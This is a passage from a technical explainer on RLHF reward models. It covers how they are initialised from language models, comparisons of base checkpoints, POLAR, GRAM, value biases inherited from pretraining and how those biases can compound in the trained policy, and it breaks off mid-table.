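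Rescaling changes the probabilities calculated from the scores. In the example, a raw gap of two points between two answers meant that people would choose the better one 88% of the time. Rescaling shrinks the gap to one point, for which the Bradley–Terry formula gives 73%. This does no harm if the score is used only as a reward, but a developer who wants to predict human choices should use the raw scores. InstructGPT's reward model avoided the problem because OpenAI only shifted its scores.

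### Why the copy starts from ρ and stays separate

In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Each time, they started again from ρ rather than from the previous reward model or the current policy π. They added a new, randomly initialized output layer and made one pass over all the labels collected so far.

The paper justifies choosing ρ over π by referring readers to its account of what went wrong when the reward model and policy shared weights, but it doesn't explain the connection. The concern was probably that reinforcement learning had already changed π's weights to score well under earlier reward models, and a copy would carry those changes into the next one. Starting again from ρ also limits overfitting. A single reward model trained continually on the growing set of labels would have seen the earliest ones 20 times.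 Starting again takes little compute, because human labels are expensive and the dataset is therefore small.

The shared version they had tried was a single network with two output layers, one for the next token and one for the score. With this design, reinforcement learning might have made the reward model better at assessing the policy's outputs, which could have made the reward model harder for the policy to exploit. Sharing would also have saved computation, since one pass through the network could produce both outputs.

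They tried several times to train a shared network for the policy and the reward model but couldn't make it work, and they blame the imbalance in the data. The policy trained on 2 million episodes and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, which is at least 33 episodes per label. For summaries, their batch sizes imply about 15,600 updates to the policy but only 1,900 to the reward model in one pass over the labels. If the shared network makes only one pass, the policy updates swamp what it learned about scoring. Matching the number of updates would take about eight passes, and the network would then overfit to the labels.

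Ziegler and colleagues give no scores for the shared networks, so it is hard to know how badly they performed or whether a better balance would have helped. They hoped that later work would solve the problem. A separate copy uses more memory, but developers can choose the reward model's learning rate, number of passes and size independently of the policy. OpenAI could not have used one reward model for every size of InstructGPT if it had shared the weights.

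### Which checkpoint to copy

Once the networks are separate, the reward model doesn't have to start from ρ. OpenAI got similar results for InstructGPT whether the reward model started from plain GPT-3, from the SFT model or from GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets. But these were all versions of GPT-3. Developers can now choose among many families of open models, most of which have had much more post-training, and the choice matters more.

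In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. After searching for a suitable learning rate, they trained each model for one pass over the same small preference dataset. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of answers in which the reward model should score the better answer higher. Half of the top 30 reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 had started from Meta's Llama 3 family, so Llama was the natural baseline.

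In each of three size groups, the best starting model beat the Llama model by 3% to 14%. These are relative gains, so a 14% gain on a score of 70 would be about ten points. Models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Google's Gemma 2 family consistently beat Llama.

Training 40 reward models to find a good one takes a lot of compute (the whole study took about 4,500 GPU-hours), so Ahrabian and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which would be best. Scores on several common benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with reward-model accuracy, but no single benchmark identified the top few models well. They did better with a simple regression that used two coding tests, a test of toxic-language detection, a test of instruction following and the number of parameters. On average, the regression's top five to ten models overlapped with the actual top five to ten 18% more than those of the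 best single benchmark.

Both studies also compared checkpoints from different stages of one model's training. The Allen Institute for AI built Tulu 3 from the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B and released a checkpoint after each of three stages: SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Malik and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench 2, a harder test that usually requires picking the one correct answer out of four. Guessing scores 25% on it and 50% on the original RewardBench, so the two columns below aren't comparable.

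| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench (Ahrabian and colleagues) | RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pre-trained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta's own post-training) | 83.2 | 72.8 |

In both studies, a pre-trained model was a worse starting point than one that had also had SFT. The later stages lowered accuracy in the first study and raised it slightly in the second, but the second column comes from reward models trained on two preference datasets combined, about 350,000 pairs in all. When Malik and colleagues used either dataset alone, the SFT checkpoint did best, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Each of their figures is also the best of several runs, and they did most of their tuning on the SFT checkpoint, so a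 difference of half a point means little. SFT is a safe starting point, and there is no good evidence that Tulu's later stages help.

Meta's Instruct model beat every Tulu checkpoint on RewardBench 2 by at least four points, even though they all started from the same pre-trained weights. So the content of the post-training matters as well as the stage. Malik and colleagues found that particular skills also appear to carry over from the policy to the reward model. Between Tulu's SFT and DPO checkpoints, the reward model's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 62.8% on maths and fell from 89.8% to 86.0% on safety. The policies themselves had changed in the same directions.

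The effect of the starting model is clearest in maths. A reward model built from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6%, compared with 61.7% for one built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 69.9% for one built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Qwen models are themselves strong at maths. A reward model built from the Qwen model with no post-training still scored 68.3%, so much of the advantage probably comes from pre-training.

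The preference data mattered about as much as the starting model. With Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the overall score was 63.7 with one dataset, 64.5 with the other and 73.3 with both. It may therefore be unwise to spend an entire fixed budget on finding the best starting model.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts well how a reward model will do at picking the best of several finished answers. Across 113 reward models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven other tests when the reward model chose among 16 answers. It predicts performance in reinforcement learning less well, because some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly when they came from a different lineage than the policy.

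### Extra pre-training for the scoring role

Predicting the next token is useful preparation for judging text, but the two tasks differ. Some developers therefore add a stage after copying the policy and before training on human labels, in which the reward model learns to compare texts using data that needs no hand labeling. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed such a stage in 2021. They called it preference-model pre-training and took the comparisons from public websites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit. Two newer methods get their comparisons from the outputs of other language models and from ordinary web text.

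Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, train the reward model to tell policies apart. Their method, POLAR, uses the earlier formula for the best policy, adjusted for a KL penalty. Solved for the reward, it becomes

r(x, y) = β log [ π\*(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the reward in effect measures how the target policy differs from the starting one. Dou and colleagues conclude that a network good at detecting differences between policies should make a good reward model, whatever the target policy is.

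To build the training data, they give a prompt to models drawn from a large and varied pool. One model, A, writes two answers, and another model, B, writes one. The reward model takes a prompt and two answers at once, a reference and a candidate, and it should give a higher score when both come from the same model:

loss = − log σ( r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁) )

No one has to label the data by hand, because the developers know which model wrote each answer. But the labels don't indicate which answer is better. A network could do well at this task by detecting formatting habits, or by scoring a bad answer highly because it resembles a bad reference. Two further steps make the reward depend more on quality. In a second training stage, people rank three answers from best to worst, and the reward model learns to score the middle answer as closer to the best than the worst one is. Then, during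 reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with a good reference answer, written by a person or a strong model, and the policy gets a higher reward for answers that the reward model scores as closer to that reference.

Dou and colleagues built the POLAR reward models from InternLM2.5 models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. They tested reward models by giving them the top-ranked answer as a reference and having them choose the better of two others. On science and technology questions, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model chose correctly 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model. The test suits POLAR because it was trained with references and the older models were not, although Dou and colleagues tried each older model with and without the reference and reported the better result.

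The reinforcement learning results are more informative because the researchers removed the ingredients one at a time. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each version of the reward model and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks:

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Ordinary reward model | 57.6 | 59.7 |
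| With reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With reference answers and POLAR pre-training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The extra pre-training added about three points with the smaller reward model and 2.4 with the larger one, more than the references did. Reward models without it still predicted human preferences well, and their weakness appeared only when a policy trained against them. The references alone can't explain the gains either, because fine-tuning the policy to imitate the same reference answers left its average almost unchanged at 56.4.

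POLAR also improves predictably with size. In tests of models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss on held-out data was proportional to N^−0.0425, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large has a loss about 9% lower. POLAR's main practical limit is that it requires a good reference answer for every training prompt, which an ordinary reward model doesn't need.

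*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses neither references nor human labels. Its method, reward-based scaling, cuts web pages into chunks of 1,536 tokens and treats the first 512 tokens of each chunk as a prompt and the rest as the answer. In each batch of 32 chunks, the reward model is trained to score each prompt's true continuation above the other 31, which makes 992 comparisons. An extra term in the loss penalises large positive or negative scores, because such rough labels don't justify extreme confidence. When a reward model trained without this penalty was used to choose among many answers to maths problems, its choices eventually became worse than random.

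The wrong continuations have to be plausible for this to work. When Fan and colleagues allowed cuts mid-sentence, many chunks in a batch came from neighbouring parts of the same text, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 7.7 points. When they cut only at the ends of sentences, they discarded many chunks and were left with batches of unrelated passages. The reward model could then reject most wrong continuations by topic alone, and accuracy rose by only 0.8 points.

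The training data was just 11 million tokens of mathematical web text, or about 7,200 chunks. The 7.7-point gain was for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose accuracy on the maths questions rose by 16.1 points. These gains are measured against the same network with a random output layer and no training, which scores close to the 25% expected from guessing. The trained model reached 36.2%. A reward model built in the same way from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct reached 57.0%, while Malik and colleagues got 73.3% from the same starting model using labelled preferences.

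Fan and colleagues also used the Qwen reward model to train policies with GRPO. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on the MATH problems rose from 26.8% to 42.0%, about the same as with one of two strong reward models trained on curated preferences. But it rose to 39.9% even when the reward came from the Qwen network with an untrained output layer, so most of the improvement didn't depend on anything the reward model had learned from web text. The trained version still beat the untrained one in all four combinations of policy and test, by 0.7 to 2.1 points.

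The evidence for POLAR as an extra stage is stronger, because Dou and colleagues measured what it adds to a reward model that is also trained on human labels. Fan and colleagues left combining their method with human labels for future work. Their method might be most useful as a first stage that reduces the number of labels needed later.

### Reward models that keep their language output

A *generative reward model* keeps the language model's original output layer. Its prompt contains the question, two answers and an instruction to say which is better. In the simplest version, the model replies with a single token, A or B, and the probability of that token is the score.

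Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, describe a reward model of this kind. To score an answer y during reinforcement learning, they first generate a reference answer and then ask for the comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, because language models tend to favour one position:

r(x, y) = ½ [ P(A | y first, reference second) + P(B | reference first, y second) ]

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.75. The drawback is that every score takes two passes through the network on a longer input.

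The generative model is mathematically similar to the ordinary reward model. Let d be the network's raw output for token A minus its raw output for token B. If A and B are the only options, the probability of A is σ(d), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Since d is a single number computed from the final list h, the generative model effectively has a one-number output layer too. But instead of random weights, this layer starts with weights from a model that can already follow an instruction to compare two answers, and h reflects both answers at once.

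GRAM trains in two stages. First, the model learns to write both answers to a prompt, one after the other, with no indication of which is better. Then it learns to predict people's choices, with 10% of the probability deliberately assigned to the wrong answer, a technique called label smoothing. With a fraction ε on the wrong answer, and A the answer people preferred, the loss works out as

loss = − log σ(d) + ε · d

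The second term stops the gap from growing without limit. With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at d = 2.2, where the model is 90% confident.

Wang and colleagues started every version from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it on the same 400,000 preference pairs. They tested the results on held-out pairs from the same source and on RewardBench, whose questions come from elsewhere:

| Type of reward model | Same source | RewardBench |
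| --- | --- | --- |
| Single score from a new output layer | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 |

The ordinary reward model fits familiar data better than the plain generative one but does much worse on unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues suggest that a powerful network overfits easily when it only has to map an answer to a number, and that having to read an instruction and two answers reduces overfitting by making the task harder. Label smoothing alone raised the plain generative model's RewardBench score only from 80.0 to 80.7, so most of GRAM's further gain seems to come from the first stage. That stage used the same 400,000 pairs with the labels removed, so the improvement required no new text.

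The first stage also reduces the need for labels. A reward model trained on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries without the first stage was right 56.5% of the time. Adding the first stage raised this to 67.4% when the first-stage data contained no summaries, and to 74.7% when it contained only summaries. After training on general preferences, GRAM reached 75.6% with 3,000 labelled summary comparisons, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on all 92,000.

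Because a generative reward model can still write, it can reason about the two answers before giving its verdict. GRAM doesn't do this, but Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such reasoning made the rewards more accurate. Some general-purpose models can do the job with no reward training. Malik and colleagues asked several to compare or rate answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, had the highest overall score in their comparison, 77.2 against 76.7 for the best purpose-built reward model. It was especially strong on maths, at 81.1%. When prompted models rate answers one at a time from 1 to 10, though, they often give several answers the same rating, which leaves a method like GRPO with less to learn from.

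Recent open recipes usually start the reward model from a model that has already had post-training, regardless of the kind of output the reward model produces. Many of the best open reward models in Malik and colleagues' comparison were built on models from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. Of the recipes described earlier, Step 3.5 Flash is closest to the original pattern because its reward model starts from its own SFT checkpoint. Rufus-Air uses an already trained reward model, so it doesn't need to choose a starting model.

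## What the reward model inherits from the model it started as

A reward model copied from a language model starts with everything that model learned about words, including which ones tend to answer a question like "What is the greatest thing ever?" Preference training mostly corrects what the comparisons cover, and labellers seldom have to choose between answers like "Freedom" and "Love". Where there are few relevant comparisons, the scores may depend on which pre-trained model the developer copied.

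In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. The pre-trained Llama and Gemma models differ in the same way.

### Scoring every one-word answer

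The method, *exhaustive token search*, comes from an earlier study, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, by Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025). They gave a reward model a question and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, including pieces of words, scraps of code and emoji. Sorting the scores ranks every token from best answer to worst, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which words to test.

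Researchers had ten public reward models score tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across all ten, the starting model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much the reward models' token rankings differed.

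The 2026 study measured this using a dictionary that psychologists compiled to analyse text. The dictionary sorts words into *agency* words, which concern a person's own goals ("success", "skills", "freedom"), and *communion* words, which concern ties to other people ("love", "friends", "relationships"). Each reward model ranked 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts, 27 asking for the best thing and 27 for the worst. Each set of 27 combined three adjectives ("best", "greatest" and "most good" in the first set), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word.

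When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The 2025 study also found that reward models tend to overvalue common words. But if the Llama-based models had ranked agency words higher only because those words were more familiar, they should have done so for both kinds of prompt.

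The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, so the two families' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. The families overlap a great deal. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from the higher family would beat one from the lower family about 61% of the time. Both families also had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based reward models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based ones averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

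A second dictionary, which covers five kinds of moral concern, gave less clear results. When the prompts asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the prompts asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. For each of authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher both times, so those results are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

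Six of the ten reward models started from Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and four started from Gemma models, three of which had 27 billion. Five developers trained the ten models, with different data and methods. Comparing these public models therefore can't separate the influence of the starting model from that of its size or the training that followed.

### The same difference in the pre-trained models

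If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already be present in the models they came from. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same 54 prompts. They found the same pattern as in the reward models, including the reversal when prompts asked for the worst thing. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions with only pre-training, so preference training can't be its original source.

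They then compared the models in a way that doesn't require choosing words beforehand. The formula behind POLAR, which recovers a reward from the best policy and its reference, also works for any two existing language models, π₁ and π₂, as long as each gives some probability to every answer:

r(x, y) = β log [ π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ] + k(x)

This is an *implicit reward*, with k(x) again constant for each prompt. No reward model was trained to produce it, but a developer who started from π₁ and maximised it perfectly, with a KL penalty of weight β towards π₁, would get π₂. Suppose π₁ answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and π₂ answers it 40%. With β = 1, and leaving out k(x), the implicit reward for "Freedom" is log 4, or about 1.39.

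The raw formula has trouble with tokens that neither model would ever use. If π₁ gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a trillion and π₂ gives it one in a billion, its implicit reward is 6.9, far above that of "Freedom". The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With p for the probability under π₁ and q for the probability under π₂, the score becomes

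½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

"Freedom" now scores 0.35 and the code fragment scores very close to zero. To check that this score can detect a change in values, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "duty". When the test prompts had the same format as the training prompts, those ten words scored highest.

The researchers then applied the score to the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, using the original prompt about the greatest thing ever. Of the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. They repeated this for all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" beat "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. Size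 differences among the public reward models therefore can't explain the result.

The rest of the list is harder to interpret. "Friend" came sixth on the Llama side, although it is a communion word. Several other high-scoring tokens were fragments such as "Un" and "Har", which could be the start of "Unity" and "Harmony", but a search over single tokens can't show how such an answer would continue.

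### How much preference training removes

To isolate the effect of the starting model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. Each run made two passes over the comparisons, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a checkpoint and scored the whole vocabulary again.

When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the next few checkpoints and levelled off about a third of the way through training. The Llama-based model still ranked agency words higher, and the Gemma-based model still ranked communion words higher, but training moved each model towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors"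 and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

The new output layer starts with random weights, so it can't be the source of the bias. The difference must come from the copied layers underneath, which either represent the words differently or change differently under the same training. One plausible explanation is that the comparisons quickly teach the output layer to reward whatever the copied network already represents as a good answer, and that later comparisons correct this only where they conflict with it. The study doesn't establish the mechanism, which its authors leave to work on the internals of the networks.

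More data helped, and its source made little difference. The researchers trained more pairs of reward models on subsets of a larger collection, Unified Feedback, and also measured a pair that another team released.

| Starting models | Comparisons | Difference at the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrower, but remains |
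| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mitigated |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma | 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, with a regulariser | More than 630,000 | Remains, and is large |

It took about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, far more than the 5,000 labels that were enough for Ziegler and colleagues' stylistic tasks. Those tasks used GPT-2, so the 100,000 figure doesn't show how much bias remained in them, but small preference datasets seem more likely to leave such bias in place.

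The last two rows show that 100,000 is not a general threshold. A reward model built from Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. On the Skywork data, its distance from the others didn't shrink and may have grown. The other team's reward models used a method that keeps the original language output layer and adds a penalty to preserve the network's ability to write. This method would plausibly preserve the network's biases too, but nobody has run the comparison without the penalty. Three of the ten public reward models came from this team, so its method may have contributed to the difference found among them.

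The controlled runs used only models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the detailed record of training comes from the single prompt about the greatest thing ever. The runs also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the copied weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Training every weight might remove more of the bias. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring replies of several tokens and found the same broad patterns, but it couldn't search every possible reply. Nobody has shown that these reward models would favour, say, an essay on self-reliance over an equally good one on friendship.

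### Why the inheritance can count twice

Suppose that the bias does affect the scores that matter in reinforcement learning. If the reward model and the reference policy ρ come from the same pre-trained model, the trained policy can then receive the bias from both. The argument starts from the best policy under a KL penalty:

π\*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The reference policy ρ is a factor in the formula for the best policy, so its biases reach the trained policy even if the reward model is perfect. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives an example with two possible answers. If the reward model scores them equally but ρ gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, the best policy does too. Using another standard measure of divergence doesn't remove this bias, because ρ is still a factor in the formula.

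Now let the reward model share some of ρ's bias. Write s(x, y) for the score that an unbiased reward model would give, and suppose that the actual score is

r(x, y) = s(x, y) + c · log ρ(y | x)

where c says how strongly the reward model favours answers that the reference policy already finds likely. Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the second term into a power of ρ:

exp( r / β ) = exp( s / β ) · ρ^(c/β)

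Multiplying by the ρ that was already there gives

π\*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x)^(1 + c/β) · exp( s(x, y) / β )

The 1 in the exponent comes from the reference policy, and the c/β comes from the reward model. If c/β = 1 and two answers have equal true merit, the reference policy's 60/40 split between them becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or 69/31 after normalizing. If c/β = 4, it becomes 88/12.

The bias needed can be very small. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, c/β = 1 requires only c = 0.02. The bias then raises the likelier answer's score by 0.02 × log(60/40), or 0.008 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this raises the predicted chance that a human prefers that answer from 50% to 50.2%. An accuracy test would never detect such a bias, yet the best policy would turn a 60/40 split between the two answers into 69/31. Real training usually stops short of the best policy, so the effect in practice should be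 smaller.

The form c · log ρ is an illustrative assumption. Christian and colleagues showed that reward models from two families differ in the same direction as the families' probabilities, but not that the scores rise in proportion to log ρ. A real inherited bias might also affect only some subjects.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, apply the same algebra to a bias that comes from human raters. They argue that people prefer familiar-sounding text and so favour answers to which a language model assigns high probability. Among 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, the likelier answer tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. The coefficient corresponding to c was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model supplied the probabilities. These values can't be used directly in the exponent above because they relate a rating to the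 average log-probability per token, while the exponent uses a reward score and the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters and copied weights both contribute a bias of this kind, the two biases add up.

Reward models scoring full-length answers also provide some direct evidence. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used five reward models to score 4,800 answers written by 24 language models, then measured how likely each answer was under each of ten language models, relative to the other nine. The average size of the correlation between this relative likelihood and the reward was only about 0.1, or about 1% of the variation in how the rewards ranked the answers. For particular language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16%, but some of these correlations were negative. In terms of the formula, c could be below zero, and the reward model would then offset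 part of ρ's bias. Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models learn these preferences from preference data containing many model-written answers, so the correlations don't prove that the preferences were inherited through copied weights.

A developer who knew c could correct for it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. One part, with weight β, rewards answers that ρ finds likely. The other, with a weight that can be called τ, rewards spreading probability over many answers. The best policy becomes

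π\*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x)^(β/τ) · exp( r(x, y) / τ )

Setting τ = β gives the ordinary KL penalty. With the biased reward, the exponent on ρ is (β + c)/τ, so setting τ = β + c makes the exponent 1 and preserves the 60/40 split. This also reduces the influence of differences in true merit, because s is divided by τ instead of β. In practice nobody knows c, so τ is another setting to tune.

Removing ρ altogether is riskier. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* tried replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability, and some of the resulting text repeated one word over and over. To fix this, it proposes using the bonus for answers that are reasonably likely under ρ and keeping the penalty for the rest.

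### Whether the bias reaches the trained policy

A concurrent study followed policies through preference training and found that the starting model had a lasting influence. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave language models short scenes about tact. In one, somebody has baked a cake and asks for an opinion, and the speaker privately gives it one to five stars. The language model chooses among eight replies, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech:

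U = ω₁ · (information) + ω₂ · (kindness) + ω₃ · (impression)

The third term measures how well a reply conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. A separate number, φ, describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. Replies with a higher U are more probable, so the fitted values summarise how a language model trades honesty against kindness.

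They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of two preference datasets, using either DPO or PPO, for eight combinations in total. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The Qwen-based policies put more weight on information and less on impression than the Llama-based ones, and the gap was still there at the end. The choice of dataset shifted the results but did not close this gap. Similarly, the reward models changed quickly at first and then kept some of their original difference.

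All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which another team had built from Llama 3. Differences between the Qwen-based and Llama-based policies in those runs must therefore come from the policies' own starting weights, including the copies that served as references. In terms of the double-counting formula, Murthy and colleagues tested the 1 in the exponent, not the c/β. The one exception to the lasting difference was φ, which ended near 0.7 for both families and both datasets under PPO, but was close to 1 for Qwen and lower for Llama under DPO. The shared reward model could have made φ more similar across the policies, though the runs weren't set up to test that.

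Biases can also reach a trained policy through the preference comparisons. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, planted biases in a starting policy and found that they passed through the preference data and the reward model and became stronger. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't start from the policy's weights, because the policy writes the answers that people compare.

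None of these studies isolates how a pre-trained model's bias passes through a reward model initialized from it to a new policy. Doing so would require training two reward models on the same comparisons, one built from Llama and one from Gemma, then fine-tuning two copies of a single policy, one against each reward model. If the bias reaches the policies, the copy trained against the Gemma-based reward model should answer "Love" more often, and the copy trained against the Llama-based one should answer "Freedom" more often. Repeating the experiment with 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons would show whether the additional data that narrows the gap between the reward models also narrows the gap between the policies.

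## Whether the reward model and the policy should share a starting model

The reward model and the policy may share only their pre-training, share some post-training too, or start from exactly the same checkpoint. One reason to build them from different models is that a bias they both inherit can affect both the policy's outputs and the scores the reward model gives them. Many developers still use a shared starting model, partly because it is convenient to reuse a checkpoint they already have.

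Meta gave an early argument for sharing a starting model in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of chat models. It started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would have the same information. Meta was concerned that a mismatch could lead to rewards for hallucinations. If the policy learned an obscure date in pre-training and the reward model didn't, the reward model has no basis for scoring the true date above an invented one, and may give the higher score to whichever answer sounds more confident. This is plausible, but Meta offered it as a rationale, not as an experimental result.

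### Seventeen reward models for one policy

The best-known experimental evidence for sharing comes from Malik and colleagues, who used PPO to train the same policy against each of 17 reward models. The policy was Tulu 3 8B after SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. A version of Tulu trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3, so a successful PPO run should score near that. Malik and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers from the same SFT policy, on seven tests.

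| Reward model | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From Tulu, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| From Tulu, trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| From Tulu, trained only on Skywork prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |

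The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were best at picking answers, but PPO against them barely improved the policy. The closest comparison is between reward models trained on both preference datasets with the same learning rate and number of passes. The policy scored 60.4 when the reward model started from Tulu, but only 54.5 and 55.8 when it started from Llama Instruct. Among the nine matched reward models, accuracy hardly affected the policy's score. Training against one that scored just 49.8 on RewardBench 2 still produced a policy that scored 60.2.

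Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both descend from the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their post-training, so this result isn't evidence against mixing model families. It also doesn't directly support Meta's argument about shared knowledge, since most of that knowledge presumably comes from pre-training. The reward model didn't have to start from the policy's exact checkpoint, either. Two of the successful reward models started from the final Tulu checkpoint, after DPO and reinforcement learning, and brought the SFT policy's score to 59.8 and 59.9.

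All 17 reward models used the same tokenizer as the policy, because running PPO with a reward model that has a different tokenizer is complicated. The experiment therefore included no reward model from Qwen or Gemma. It also had only one policy, Tulu. The Llama-based reward models were not used to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct itself, so it is hard to tell whether they were a bad match for Tulu or would have been poor rewards for any policy.

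The scale of the scores could matter too, since a narrower range of scores gives a reward model less influence relative to the KL penalty. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with β = 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. That change is equivalent to multiplying every score by about 1.5, so it would correct only a modest difference in scale.

RewardBench 2 accuracy predicted performance much better in best-of-16 selection, where the correlation was 0.87, than in PPO. The 16 candidates came from the Tulu SFT policy, so the Llama-based reward models could evidently rank Tulu's answers well. Their poor results in PPO must therefore have another cause.

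### Ranking answers and spacing them out

One candidate is the spacing of the scores. A reward model can put every answer in the right order and still give a policy little to learn from if the answers that the policy usually writes all get nearly the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the *reward variance*, which for a prompt x is

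Var = ½ · average of ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )²

where y and y′ are two independent answers from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance also depends on the gaps between them and on how often the policy writes each answer. Take a prompt with three possible answers, two policies and two reward models:

| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Reward model A | Reward model B |
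| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst | 50% | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 49% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Best | 1% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

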